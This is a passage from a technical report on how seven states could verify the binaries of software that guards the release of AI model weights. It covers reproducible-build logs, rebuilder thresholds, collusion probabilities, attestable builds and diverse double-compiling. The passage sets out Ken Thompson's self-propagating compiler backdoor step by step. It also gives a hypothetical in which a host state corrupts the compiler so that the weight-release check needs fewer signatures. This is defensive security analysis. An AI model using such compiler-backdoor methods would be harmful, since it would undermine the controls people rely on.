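To prove that report 3 is in the log, the operator supplies L₄ and H(L₁ ‖ L₂). The reader hashes report 3, combines the result with these two values and checks that the final hash matches the root. In a log of a million reports, such a proof needs only about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, so a state that saved yesterday's root would notice if the host deleted or rewrote a report.

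The operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different states. The usual defence is a witness, a party that watches the log and confirms that it only grows. Participants in the 2024 summit noted that a witness is far cheaper to run than a rebuilder, and all seven states could afford to run one. They also worried that a secret entered by mistake could not be removed from an append-only log. They suggested logging only hashes and keeping the documents elsewhere, which would also let a state withhold details of its build machines until they were needed in a dispute.

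Reproducible-builds projects still lack such logs, and Levsen's slides of October 2025 appeal for help in setting them up.

### Rebuilding systems already in use

kpcyrd, in *rebuilderd*, describes a program that watches the packages of a Linux distribution, schedules a rebuild of each one on worker machines and checks whether the result is identical. Levsen counted about five installations for Arch Linux, five for Debian and one for Fedora. Each publishes its own findings, and users who want a second opinion have to query another installation. Debian's public one recreates the original build conditions as closely as it can, and leaves deliberate variation to the separate test system. kpcyrd warns that a failed rebuild is still more likely to come from an unstable build process than from an attack.

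By default, rebuilderd retries failed rebuilds. That is sensible when checking thousands of public packages, but in the seven-state case a mismatch that disappeared on the second attempt would still need an explanation. A state should log every attempt and keep every binary that did not match.

A second group of tools is used to make decisions based on the findings. In-toto is a standard format for signed statements about the steps in making software. An example policy file in the slides *in-toto* defines a "rebuild" step and specifies the command to run, the keys that may sign the result and the number of signatures required. NYU Secure Systems Lab's *in-toto at the Reproducible Builds Summit-Paris 2018* (2019) describes how the group and community members applied the format to Debian, with rebuilders at New York University and the University of Bergen. Before installing a package, the user's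 computer fetched the rebuilders' statements and checked them against a local policy, which could require a minimum number of trusted rebuilders to agree.

Newer tools have returned to that idea. Since September 2025, rebuilderd has signed its in-toto statements with a long-term key (kpcyrd, 2025, *rebuilderd v0.25.0*). Two months later, kpcyrd released repro-threshold, a tool for Debian's package installer (kpcyrd, 2025, *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*). Users choose the rebuilders they trust and set how many of them must have reproduced a package. The documentation, *repro-threshold 0.1.0*, calls the tool "very experimental" and says its main assumption is that users trust their chosen rebuilders not to collude in numbers large enough to meet the threshold. The rebuilders can also see which packages a user is interested in.

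Too many packages still fail to reproduce, so repro-threshold lets users put some of them on a "blindly trust" list. kpcyrd gives the Linux kernel as an example, so the exception can cover the most powerful program on the computer. The seven states should have no such list for enforcement software.

Lila spreads the work of building among its participants. An earlier check of the whole Nix collection took 15,000 hours of build time on ten machines, Malka and Engelen recalled in a conference talk, and the public had to trust the researchers' result. With Lila, a small program runs after each build on a participant's computer, hashes the recipe and the outputs, signs the hashes and sends them to a server. By January 2026 an experimental installation had collected more than 150,000 reports, and its dashboards had helped experts find faulty packages. Lila now supplies the data for the Nix project's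 public reproducibility reports.

It still relies on a central server, a limitation that Malka and Engelen acknowledge. Participants sign their own hashes, so the operator cannot forge a report, but the design as described has no way to detect that the operator has dropped one. A lost report would leave only a small gap in public monitoring statistics, but among the seven states it could be the only report of a mismatch. This is a strong reason to use an append-only log.

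Bitcoin Core and Tor Browser come closer to what the states need, because several people build each release before the public gets it. Bitcoin Core's builders first compile the binaries from source using Guix, a package system that fixes the build environment. Holders of the signing keys then make signatures for the Windows and macOS versions and send them to the builders, who attach them in a second stage. For each stage, each builder signs a file of hashes and places it in a public repository. Anyone may take part, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *the core issue beneath the binary verifying trust*, and many people who write no code for the project do. achow101 (2021), in *guix*, added an option that compares one builder's hashes with everyone else's to show whose results differ.

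A late Bitcoin builder can read the earlier hash files before signing because they are public. In the three-state example, C could copy in the same way. According to Reproducible Builds' 2024 notes, Tor's builders start without a known hash and work towards agreement by building the same thing many times. The seven states should also start without a known hash, though the notes do not mention any safeguard against copying within the group.

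### What the 2025 summit left open

Participants in the October 2025 Reproducible Builds summit spent several sessions on how to trust rebuilders that sometimes fail and sometimes behave maliciously. Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions* lists three possible foundations for that trust. A web of trust, in which participants vouch for one another, is described in the notes as unworkable. The other two are trust in organisations one already knows and a formal authority like those that certify websites. The participants did not choose between these two. They accepted that a signed statement can still be dishonest, since "if someone wants to lie, they can lie", and agreed that an in-toto statement alone does not contain enough information for someone else to repeat the build.

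Reproducible Builds reports that participants in another session raised free-riding, collusion and how to withdraw a mistaken result without revoking the rebuilder's key. They could not find a way to reach a common verdict while leaving everyone free to choose whom to trust. One participant said that a build is probably fine if the Russians, the Chinese and the Americans all agree on it. That is close to the seven-state case, but it holds only if each of the three did its own build.

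The Reproducible Builds list of requirements from the third session puts secure identification of each rebuilder and statements that it cannot later deny among the essentials, but makes a way to verify that a rebuilder did the work optional. This ranking is understandable for a community of volunteers. Governments can settle identity by exchanging public keys when they sign the agreement, but they have more difficulty establishing that the work was done, because some of them have a motive to report builds they never did. A state can withdraw a mistake by adding a signed correction to the log and leaving the original in place.

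The summit's list requires that users be able to delegate their trust within limits, and some of the seven states may want to rely on a neighbour's rebuild. That is reasonable for a state's own decisions, but a joint count should still treat the neighbour's build as one report, however many states rely on it.

Another idea from Vienna could help expose copying. Candau's notes describe a proposal to duplicate Debian's build infrastructure, deliberately inject faults and see whether an alarm sounds. The seven states could agree that the host will sometimes submit a harmlessly altered binary, at times known only to the host and a referee. States that had built the program themselves would report a mismatch, while a state that had only copied the host's number would report a match. The test would not work if the host warned friendly states in advance.

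### Letting a chip vouch for one build

Hugenroth and colleagues propose an alternative, the attestable build, which relies on a certificate signed by a chip. The build server starts a fresh trusted execution environment, or enclave, from a public disk image whose hash anyone can compute. A small supervising program inside the enclave opens a sandbox, a closed-off space for running untrusted code, and the sandbox downloads the source code. Before any build command runs, the sandbox reports the source's hash to the supervisor, which accepts it only once, so a malicious build script cannot change the record of which source was used. When the build ends, the sandbox reports the binary's hash. The certificate covers the disk image, the source and the binary. It goes into an append-only log, and a recipient can check it without compiling anything.

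Hugenroth and colleagues measured the overhead on eleven programs, compared with an ordinary sandbox outside any enclave. The hardened version in the last column intercepts every request the build makes to the operating system.

| | No enclave | Enclave | Enclave with hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven programs | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min (+14%) | 2 h 14 min (+62%) |
| The Clang compiler alone | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |

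These times leave out the enclave's 42-second start-up, which would probably take longer than compiling a program as small as the enforcement software, though neither delay would matter to a government.

Rival states would still have to trust the maker of the chip. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro system, where Amazon supplies both the software that separates the virtual machines and the hardware that signs. Hugenroth and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving security properties, and found no successful attack, but the proof assumes that the enclave is trustworthy. If the host's government could compel the chip's maker to help, the host might obtain a valid certificate for a build that never happened. The other states would have no evidence about the build apart from that certificate.

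Hugenroth and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that an attacker must interfere while the build is running, which limits the opportunity. That helps less here, since the host owns the building and the machine and can choose when to interfere. They also propose cancelling the certificates of any chip found to be broken, but a state that had discovered such a weakness would have strong reason to keep it secret.

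They propose guarding against a dishonest manufacturer by running the same reproducible build in enclaves from several makers, such as Intel, AMD and Arm, and comparing the results. The result can be trusted if at least one maker is honest, and nobody has to decide which one. But Intel and AMD are American and Arm is British, so the Chinese or Russian government might regard all three as one bloc and insist on adding a processor of its own. Because this method requires a reproducible build, the states would still have to do all the preparatory work.

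Attestable builds may be more useful as evidence that a rebuilder did its work. If state C compiled inside an enclave, the certificate would show the other states that a build took place, even if C's ally had already given it the hash. C could fake the certificate only by defeating the chip, which is much harder than copying a number. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that projects with reproducible builds might need fewer independent builders if those builders used enclaves. States that distrust the chip's maker could still demand the certificate in addition to the commitment, and would lose nothing if the certificate proved worthless.

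## How many states need to rebuild

A state that rebuilds the software itself does not need anyone else's report to trust the binary, unless it doubts its own machines or tools. The number of rebuilders matters to states that cannot rebuild, and to the seven states as a group, which must decide together when a new binary may go into use.

The usual rule is a k-of-n threshold, under which the states accept a binary once at least k of the n rebuilders have reported a match. Open-source projects use such thresholds, but no group of governments is known to do so. The probabilities in the examples below are assumptions, chosen to show how the rules differ.

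### Accepting a bad binary and blocking a good one

A threshold can fail in two ways. It can accept a bad binary, meaning one that does not correspond to the agreed source code, or it can block a good one. Let p be the probability that a rebuilder is corrupt, in the sense that it reports a match with a bad binary. Its government may be lying, an intruder may control its build machine, or its tools may add the same alteration as the host's. Let q be the probability that an honest rebuilder fails to report a match with a good binary, perhaps because a machine broke or the build contains an accidental difference that the acceptance test missed. If the rebuilders are independent of one another, then

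P(accept a bad binary) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

P(block a good binary) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from n − k + 1 to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j rebuilders out of n. The formula for a bad binary adds up the cases in which at least k rebuilders are corrupt. The formula for a good binary adds up the cases in which so many fail that fewer than k remain to report a match.

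Suppose there are five rebuilders, each with a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 5 per cent chance of failing innocently. If all five must report a match, a bad binary is accepted only if all five are corrupt, a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. A good binary is accepted only if none of them fails, a probability of 0.95⁵, or 0.774, so the states block a good binary 22.6 per cent of the time. If three matches out of five are enough, the chance of accepting a bad binary is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.86 per cent.

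| Rule | Chance of accepting a bad binary | Chance of blocking a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 22.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.003% |

The middle column assumes that the host has already submitted a bad binary, so the overall risk is lower than the column shows. Even so, accepting a bad binary is worse than blocking a good one. If the states block a good binary, they lose time but can keep running the fallback binary, the last version that every required rebuilder matched. If they accept a bad one, the weights may leave the data centre, and nobody can recall them.

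This favours a high k, which is easier to tolerate if innocent failures are rare. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), Andrew Ayer has independently checked more than 2,672 builds of the Go toolchain, and every one matched. If the true failure rate were as high as 0.11 per cent, a run that long without a failure would happen about one time in 20. If each rebuilder failed 0.1 per cent of the time, requiring all five rebuilders to match would block a good binary only 0.5 per cent of the time. Ayer's record is better evidence about the software than about governments, whose staff may also miss a deadline or load the wrong disk.

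Existing projects seem to set their thresholds by convention. Bitcoin Core's release instructions used to require three or more people with matching builds before the maintainers combined the signatures and published. The developer glozow (2024), in *doc*, raised the number to six, describing the old instructions as outdated, but gives no calculation for either number.

Bitcoin Core fixes k but lets anyone join, so n can grow. If a project accepted any six matches, and each builder had a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the probability of at least six false matches would be 0.015 per cent with ten builders and 1.1 per cent with 20. An attacker could also add builders on purpose. *Reproducible builds and distributed CI* (Wiedemann 2019) replies to Arnout Engelen, who had warned that someone could buy or hijack enough build machines in an open pool to reach any threshold. A treaty with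 a fixed list of seven keys avoids this, provided that each state has only one.

### Rebuilders that fail together

The formulas above assume that each rebuilder's outcome is independent of the others'. This does not hold in a common-cause compromise, when one corruption reaches several rebuilders through a shared tool or supplier. One example is a shared corrupted compiler, which Drexel and colleagues also warn about.

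Let c be the probability of a compromise that makes every rebuilder match a bad binary. Under unanimity, the chance of accepting a bad binary becomes

c + (1 − c) pⁿ.

With c at 1 per cent and p at 10 per cent, the risk is 1.99 per cent with two rebuilders, 1.10 per cent with three and 1.001 per cent with five. With ten, it is 1 per cent to many decimal places. For any other threshold, the binomial sum replaces pⁿ in the formula, so three of five gives 1.85 per cent. Halving c would cut the risk under five of five to about 0.5 per cent, whereas adding rebuilders without reducing c could never bring it below 1 per cent.

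One participant at the 2025 summit wanted to make tampering "exponentially expensive for attackers", according to Reproducible Builds' *Distributed verification*. The term pⁿ shrinks exponentially as n grows, but c doesn't depend on n.

Innocent failures can share a cause too, such as a tool whose version nobody specified. When Solarin and colleagues tried re-running projects' own release workflows, they recovered one package, which matched only because its workflow specified a tool version that their own method had missed. A version missing from the build specification could therefore make all six rebuilders outside the host state fail together. The six mismatches would look like overwhelming evidence of tampering, even though a single mistake had caused them all.

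Governments also collude. Suppose that the seven states accept a binary only if at least five of them, counting the host, report a match. If each state independently has a 10 per cent chance (p) of falsely reporting a match, the chance of accepting a bad binary is 0.018 per cent. But if the binary is bad, the host is the most likely culprit, and it is bound to report a match. It then needs only four false matches from the other six states, which raises the risk to 0.13 per cent. If three allies are willing to vouch for the binary, the host needs only one more false match from the remaining three states, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent.

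A state could also try to have its view counted more than once by registering a ministry, a university and a contractor as separate rebuilders. Aarne and Petrie consider giving a state several votes on the rules for AI chips, cast by independent representatives, but expect governments to make those representatives vote as a bloc. We should expect governments to control rebuilders in the same way, so only one report per state should count.

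Corrupt rebuilders can also report false mismatches. If each of the five in the earlier example does so whenever it is corrupt, requiring all five to match blocks a good binary 54 per cent of the time, while requiring only three matches blocks it 2.4 per cent of the time. Unanimity therefore depends much more on the rebuilders' good faith.

### Trusting the hash that most builders report

Lamb and Zacchiroli describe two ways for a user to learn which hash to expect. A few trusted parties can publish it, or members of a loose community of semi-trusted builders can each announce their own result. If the builders disagree, Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that users might trust the hash reported by at least half of them. An attacker would then have to take over at least half of the builders to make users run a malicious file. Users should refuse any download whose hash differs from the one they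 have chosen.

In their illustration, a user rejects a software vendor's file because it differs from the one that several independent builders produced. A majority is useful there because it works against the party that distributes the binary. Among the seven states, it could work in the host's favour, because the host and three allies would form a majority of four and could approve an altered binary over the objections of the other three.

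The threshold for accepting a binary must be at least as high as the threshold for any decision that the binary enforces. Releasing the weights takes five signatures. If four states were enough to accept a binary, those four could install a binary that requires only four signatures, or a single signature.

A literal reading of "at least half" also allows ties. If the six states outside the host split three against three, each hash has the support of half the builders. Requiring more than half prevents two hashes from both qualifying, but it may leave none that qualifies. With five builders, for example, two corrupt ones could report one hash, two honest ones could report another, and the fifth could report a third because of an accidental difference. Choosing the most common hash wouldn't help either, because corrupt builders can agree on one hash while an unstable build gives honest builders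 several different ones.

Lamb and Zacchiroli offer the rule tentatively and leave a practical way of settling on the valid hash to future work. The software company Tweag (2022) discussed the same problem for Trustix, its tool for comparing binaries from independent providers. It concluded that none of the consensus methods it had examined from other decentralised systems would work, and chose a much simpler rule. One of those methods suits services that run on many servers with a single owner, whereas here seven governments each own a server.

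### Whether the others may outvote a mismatch

One argument for letting the other states outvote a mismatch is that most mismatches have innocent causes, as kpcyrd warned users of rebuilderd. If one faulty machine can stop every update, states may abandon the rule that allows it. A necessary security fix could wait for weeks because one rebuilder had a bad memory chip. Requiring unanimity also lets any government block an update for reasons unrelated to the binary.

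Suppose that four of five rebuilders report a match and one honestly reports a mismatch, and that before any reports came in there was a 1 per cent chance that the binary was bad. The table gives the chance that it is bad after all five reports. That chance, and so whether this argument holds, depends on how often an honest build gives a different hash by accident and on whether the four that reported a match might be working together.

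| | Accidental difference in 5% of builds | Accidental difference in 0.1% of builds |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilders independent, each corrupt with probability 10% | 0.002% | 0.09% |
| Also a 10% chance that the other four vouch together for a bad binary | 2.2% | 48% |

Outvoting the dissenter is sensible when builds are unstable and the rebuilders are independent. If the build is stable and some states may be acting as a bloc, a lone mismatch leaves close to even odds that the dissenter is right. Careful preparation makes mismatches rare and each one more informative, and enforcement software should be in the right-hand column.

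Wiedemann, who works on the Linux distribution openSUSE, makes the general point that when all but one builder agree, the odd one out is not necessarily wrong. He adds that users who want to be sure must count at least one builder they trust. A state that did its own build is its own trusted builder, so being outvoted gives it no reason to change its mind.

A mismatch also differs from a vote against a policy. Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of approving new rules for AI chips, one requiring every major state or bloc to sign and the other requiring only a supermajority. They expect major states to insist on a veto, because without one, other states could agree on rules that harm them. A government may veto a rule simply because it dislikes it, whereas a rebuild report is a factual claim that engineers can check by examining the mismatched binary, the log and the inputs. If other states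 outvoted the report, they would reach a decision without establishing which binary the source produces.

Some tools report that builds differ without determining which one is correct. The "challenge" command in GNU Guix lists the packages for which download servers differ from the user's own build or from each other. In the manual's example, one server's results always differ, which points to a problem with that server. The seven states would rarely see such a pattern, because they would have only a few releases of one program to compare.

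The states can keep most of the benefit of a threshold by treating a missing report differently from a mismatch. A missing report contains no evidence against the binary, so the other states may proceed without it. A mismatch blocks the binary's use until someone has explained it. Many innocent failures lead to a missing report, not a mismatch. In Nanni and colleagues' rebuilds of Android apps, about three-quarters of the failures were builds that never finished.

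Suppose that, in the example with five rebuilders, an honest rebuilder returns no result 4 per cent of the time and accidentally gets a different hash 1 per cent of the time. If the states accept a binary only when at least three rebuilders match and none reports a mismatch, they accept a bad binary with a probability of 0.004 per cent, compared with 0.86 per cent if any three matches are enough. They block a good binary 5 per cent of the time, compared with 22.6 per cent if all five must match. However, a single false report of a mismatch is enough to cause a delay.

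### States that cannot rebuild

A state that cannot rebuild such a small program probably has enough computing power but lacks engineers it trusts or a compiler whose origin it can vouch for. It can delegate the rebuild by accepting reports from rebuilders it has chosen.

A small state should choose rebuilders that are unlikely to collude with each other, even if it trusts none of them fully. Aarne and Petrie make a similar argument about chips that contain one security processor from each of two rival blocs. A country outside both blocs can trust such a chip as long as it trusts the blocs not to collude. Similarly, a small state could require a match from a rebuilder in each bloc, which would give it much more assurance than three matches from close allies of the host.

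A proposal for Guix, quoted in an email by Christine Lemmer-Webber, combines the two kinds of trust. A user would accept a binary if one fully trusted server offers it, or if several partly trusted servers offer the same one. The proposal's author pointed out a possible flaw. A server appears to sign whatever it distributes, regardless of who built it, so several signatures might trace back to one build. A delegating state should therefore count only signed statements that the signer compiled the program itself.

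Delegation can also undermine the joint count. If three of the seven states hire the same laboratory and each submits its result as a separate report, a corrupt laboratory supplies three false matches at once. Under a five-of-seven rule, this raises the chance of accepting a bad binary about 30-fold, from 0.018 to 0.52 per cent. Each state should therefore disclose whom it relies on, so that the others can count the laboratory's result once. At the 2025 summit, one participant considered collusion acceptable if it was explicit and visible to users, a remark linked to delegation in the notes.

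The summit's participants did not settle how far delegation may go. Reproducible Builds' *Distributed verification II* includes the idea of curators who keep lists of trustworthy rebuilders, but sets no limit on the number of levels of delegation. The later requirements in *Distributed verification III* allow delegation only within limits. One level is safer for governments, because a longer chain makes it harder to see that two states depend on the same laboratory. kpcyrd's repro-threshold can already load a public list of suggested rebuilders, which is convenient but could lead many users to the same few rebuilders.

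Small states could also pool their resources. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states too weak to have their own veto over chip rules could act as one collective approver. Such a group could do its own rebuild in a jointly staffed laboratory, and the result would count as one report under the joint rule.

Wiedemann mentions a less demanding option, modelled on airport security, of checking a random 10 per cent of builds and punishing any cheating. A state with one borrowed team could do this, and the host wouldn't know in advance which versions it would check. But a host that cheated only once would have a 90 per cent chance of going undetected, and one bad binary may be enough to lose the weights. Random checks are better suited to collections of thousands of packages.

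### Conditions for choosing n and k

The participants in Vienna thought that the number of builders who must agree depends on the setting, so users should be able to configure it, with sensible defaults. They said "5 out of 7" might be good enough but did not explain why. The seven states can work out a number from the risks they want to guard against.

Let b be the largest number of states, including the host, that might vouch together for a bad binary. The threshold has to be higher, so k ≥ b + 1. Let f be the number of states whose reports might be missing for innocent reasons. The others must be able to reach the threshold without them, so k ≤ n − f. Both conditions can hold only if

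n ≥ b + f + 1.

If the states fear a coalition of the host and three allies, and want to tolerate two missing reports, then b is 4, f is 2 and n must be at least 7. With seven states, the only threshold that satisfies both conditions is five. If they fear a coalition of five, they need six of seven and can tolerate only one missing report. Blocking a proposal takes n − k + 1 votes, not n − k as Aarne and Petrie state. Under a five-of-seven threshold, the binary can still pass with two missing reports but not with three.

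The matching rebuilds should also come from more than one bloc, so that five friendly governments cannot approve a binary that their rivals have not checked. The number of matches required should be no lower than the number of signatures needed to release the weights, which is also five in this case. An unexplained mismatch should stop the binary even when enough other states have reported a match.

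Adding rebuilders helps only while independent corruption is a larger risk than a common cause. If every rebuild must match, the two risks are equal when pⁿ = c, where p is the chance that any one of the n rebuilders is independently corrupted and c is the chance that a common cause corrupts them all. With p at 10 per cent and c at 1 per cent, that happens at two rebuilders. Beyond three or four, the states would gain more from diversifying their toolchains than from recruiting another government.

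The states should also agree in advance what happens when membership changes. If two states leave and k stays at five, the rule becomes five of five, and a single missing report blocks approval. Lowering k to three would again allow two missing reports, but the host and two allies could then approve a binary on their own. If all four members of the original coalition remain, the states have to find new rebuilders or accept the delays that come with unanimity.

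## Checking the compiler by diverse double-compiling

All seven states build the enforcement software with the same compiler, so if that compiler is corrupt, seven honest rebuilds can match and still be compromised. Diverse double-compiling tests for this. A state compiles the agreed compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and checks whether the final binary is identical to the agreed compiler's. Programmers have applied the test to real compilers, but its use by governments, as described here, is a design proposal.

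### How a compiler can pass on hidden code

Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, and use the binary of one version to compile the next. Drexel and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people must always trust some initial binary. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who evaluated the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force in 1974, warned that an intruder could plant a trap door (a hidden way in) in its compiler for the language PL/I (quoted in Wheeler 2009, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*). Because that compiler was itself written in PL/I, the trap door could survive every recompilation.

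Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made the attack famous in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. His version targets the Unix compiler for the C language and has four steps.

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret way to log in with full control of the machine.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it puts both changes into the new binary.
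3. The attacker compiles the altered source and installs the result as the standard compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source.

From then on, anyone who reads the compiler's source finds nothing wrong, but when they compile it, the installed binary detects its own source and adds both changes again. Thompson also altered the disassembler, a tool for reading binaries, to hide the extra code. Wheeler reports Thompson's conclusion that reading source code, however carefully, cannot make an untrusted program safe to use.

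Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs and said that the compiler never left the company. The dissertation reports that nobody detected it, but *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* later corrected this account. Thompson wrote in 2021 that a bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time the group recompiled it. The group noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying part broke, though Thompson was not sure that they ever understood what they had found.

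In an attack on the seven states, the first change would target the enforcement software instead of the login program. The compiler would detect the comparison with five signatures and write four into the binary. The host's engineers would know what to target because they would help write that part of the source, which an outsider would have to guess. The build specification would list the corrupted compiler's hash, so all seven states would fetch the same file and find the hash correct. Their commitments would agree, the log would record seven matches, and the attested hash would be the expected one.

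Attackers have already used programmers' tools to spread malicious code. Wheeler cites Win32.Induc, a virus found in 2009 that modified compilers for the Delphi language so that every program they compiled carried the virus. In 2015 attackers persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software. FireEye, a security firm Wheeler cites, estimated that it added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps.

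### Why each state cannot simply use its own compiler

Recompiling the agreed compiler from clean source does not remove the attack, because the corrupted binary does the recompiling. Many compiler projects test a compiler by having it build itself, then having the new binary build the same source again. If the two resulting binaries differ, the compiler has a fault. A corrupted compiler can pass this test because it adds the same hidden code each time.

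If each state instead built the enforcement software with its own national compiler, the states could no longer check builds by comparing hashes. Two correct compilers use different instructions and arrange them differently, so they produce different binaries from the same source. State B's hash would differ from the host's on every release even if everyone were honest, so a mismatch would not be evidence that someone had altered the software.

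The states would then need to show that two different binaries behave the same way, and Wheeler explains that no method can decide this for every pair of programs. If such a method existed, two programs could each apply it to the pair they form. They could then behave differently if the answer was "equivalent" and identically if it was "different", which would make the answer wrong in both cases.

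Diverse double-compiling avoids the problem because each state uses its national compiler only to test the agreed compiler, and all seven still build the enforcement software with the agreed one. In the test, each state compares two copies of the agreed compiler, which should be identical if nobody has interfered.

### Two compilations and one comparison

Henry Spencer, a programmer, proposed the idea in a very short online post in 1998. Wheeler gave it a name, worked out its assumptions and demonstrated it. His notation uses four inputs:

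- cA is the compiler under test, in this case the binary of the agreed compiler.
- sA is the source from which cA supposedly came.
- sP is the source of the parent compiler, which supposedly compiled sA to make cA. It is often an older version of sA, or sA itself.
- cT is the second compiler, which the tester trusts for this one task.

If compile(s, c) stands for the binary that compiler c makes from source s, the test is:

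1. stage1 = compile(sP, cT)
2. stage2 = compile(sA, stage1)
3. Check whether stage2 and cA are identical to the last bit.

The stage1 binary looks very different from the official parent compiler because cT generated its instructions. But both come from sP, so they translate programs by the same rules. Wheeler illustrates this with a C program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will almost certainly turn it into different binaries, but both binaries must print 4. A compiler's output is itself a binary, so stage1 and the official parent should produce the same file, cA, when both are given sA.

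He strongly recommends a regeneration check first, in which the tester repeats the process that supposedly produced cA and sees whether cA comes out. Like the control in an experiment, this check shows whether the tester knows all the relevant settings. A corrupted compiler can pass it, so it cannot replace diverse double-compiling.

### An example with invented hashes

Suppose the supplier of the agreed compiler compiled its source with an older compiler, used the result to compile the same source again, and released the second binary. The compiler is then its own parent, so sP and sA are the same. State B tests it with a national compiler, cT. The table gives the first four characters of an invented hash for each file.

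| | Agreed compiler honest | Agreed compiler corrupted | Both compilers carry the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| cA, as listed in the build specification | 7f3a | c41d | c41d |
| Regeneration check: cA compiles its own source | 7f3a | c41d | c41d |
| stage1: cT compiles the source | 90de | 90de | b802 |
| stage2: stage1 compiles the source | 7f3a | 7f3a | c41d |
| Result | Match | Mismatch | False match |

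The regeneration check succeeds in every column, so it cannot expose the attack. In the second column, stage2 is the binary that the source should have produced, and it differs from the one on the list. The corrupted binary was not used to make stage1 or stage2, so it could not add its hidden code to them.

In the third column, cT detects the compiler's source and puts the attack into stage1, which passes it on to stage2. State B gets a match and wrongly accepts the compiler. The test therefore relies on a second compiler that does not carry a matching attack.

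State B never compiles the enforcement software with cT. If the test succeeds, State B builds that software with cA, as the others do, and compares hashes as usual.

### What the proof establishes

Wheeler first proves, in four steps, that if stage2 equals cA, then cA does exactly what sA specifies.

1. The second compiler translates sP accurately, so stage1 does what sP specifies.
2. What sP specifies is a compiler that translates sA accurately, so stage1 does that.
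3. Therefore stage2 does what sA specifies.
4. If cA is identical to stage2, cA also does what sA specifies.

This would be of little use if honest compilers never matched, so he also proves that they always match under certain conditions. A mismatch therefore means that at least one condition is false, but it does not by itself show which one. The two proofs rest on different assumptions.

| Assumption | Conclusion that needs it | How it could fail |
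|---|---|---|
| cT translates sP accurately | Both | cT carries a matching attack, or a bug in cT affects this program |
| sP describes a compiler that translates sA accurately | A match shows that cA is faithful to sA | The parent's source itself contains an attack on sA |
| The tester runs both compilations as described and compares the right files | Both | An intruder controls the test machine |
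| cA came from compiling sA with the official parent and the recorded settings | Honest compilers match | The supplier's records omit an option or a folder name |
| The official parent binary is faithful to sP | Honest compilers match | An earlier compiler was corrupt or had a bug |
| A compiler built accurately from sP is deterministic and portable when it compiles sA | Honest compilers match | The output depends on uninitialised memory, the date or chance |

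A compiler is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. Here it needs to do so only for the input sA, and cT need not be deterministic. If determinism fails, the usual result is a false alarm. The first proof does not depend on determinism, so a match still counts as evidence.

Portability means the output does not change with the machine or with the compiler that built the program. C guarantees only that its basic integer type can hold 16-bit numbers. If the parent compiler's source relies on that type holding larger numbers, stage1 may behave differently from the official parent, even though both are correct translations of the source.

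One condition is that the official parent is faithful to its source, sP. A third proof shows that this holds if an even earlier compiler translated sP accurately, which may be easier for a tester to confirm.

The automated theorem prover Prover9 found all three proofs, the longest of which has 30 lines, and a separate program, Ivy, checked them. A third program, Mace4, confirmed that the assumptions of each proof do not contradict one another. An error in the logic is therefore unlikely. The states would mainly be uncertain whether the assumptions hold on the day of the test, especially the one about cT.

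### Why the second compiler may be slow, faulty or hostile

The second compiler only has to translate one program correctly, once. It may be slow and produce slow code, since stage1 only has to run long enough to make stage2. It may lack features that sP does not use, and may even produce code for a different type of processor. Wheeler suggests that a simple compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness would make a good cT even if its output were too slow for everyday use. An example is CompCert, which translates a large part of C.

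A bug in cT matters only if it affects the translation of sP. If it does, stage2 will usually differ from cA, and the state will have to investigate a false alarm.

The same reasoning applies if State B's compiler, cT, is corrupt in some other way. Suppose it secretly adds a backdoor to every web browser it compiles. The test doesn't compile a browser, so the code that adds the backdoor never runs. If cT also added something to stage1, stage2 would either be unaffected or differ from cA, unless the hidden code in cT made stage2 an exact copy of the corrupted cA. To produce that false match, an attacker would have to plant a trigger for the agreed compiler in cT and make it add precisely the code hidden in cA.

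John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, so two compilers might also share a mistake. Wheeler accepts that the test would not detect two compilers mistranslating sP and sA in the same way. But self-copying code that targets particular programs takes deliberate and clever work, so two teams would be extremely unlikely to write the same attack by accident.

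The attacker also has to act first. A state can choose its second compiler after someone has corrupted the agreed one, use several in turn, or write one and keep it secret. To be sure of escaping detection, the attacker would have to corrupt every compiler that any of the other states might choose. How hard that is depends on how much the available compilers have in common.

If a state keeps its second compiler, cT, secret, the other six states cannot check that it did the test. The expected answer, the hash of cA, is in the build specification, so a state could claim a match without doing the test, and commitments would not prevent this. The hash of stage1 is more useful because it depends on cT. A state could publish that hash and later let the others repeat the test with the same cT, provided that cT is deterministic.

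### TinyCC, Lisp and GCC

Wheeler first tried the test on TinyCC, a small C compiler by Fabrice Bellard, with GCC as the second compiler. The results differed at first for three innocent reasons. One was that TinyCC's supporting library came in an archive format that stores timestamps, so he compared the library's main file before it went into the archive.

Another difference came from a bug in how TinyCC compiled conversions from 8-bit to 32-bit numbers. TinyCC's own code relies on such a conversion to test whether a constant is small enough to store in one byte instead of four. GCC compiled the conversion correctly, so a TinyCC compiled by GCC produced 3-byte instructions in places where a TinyCC compiled by itself produced 6-byte instructions with the same effect.

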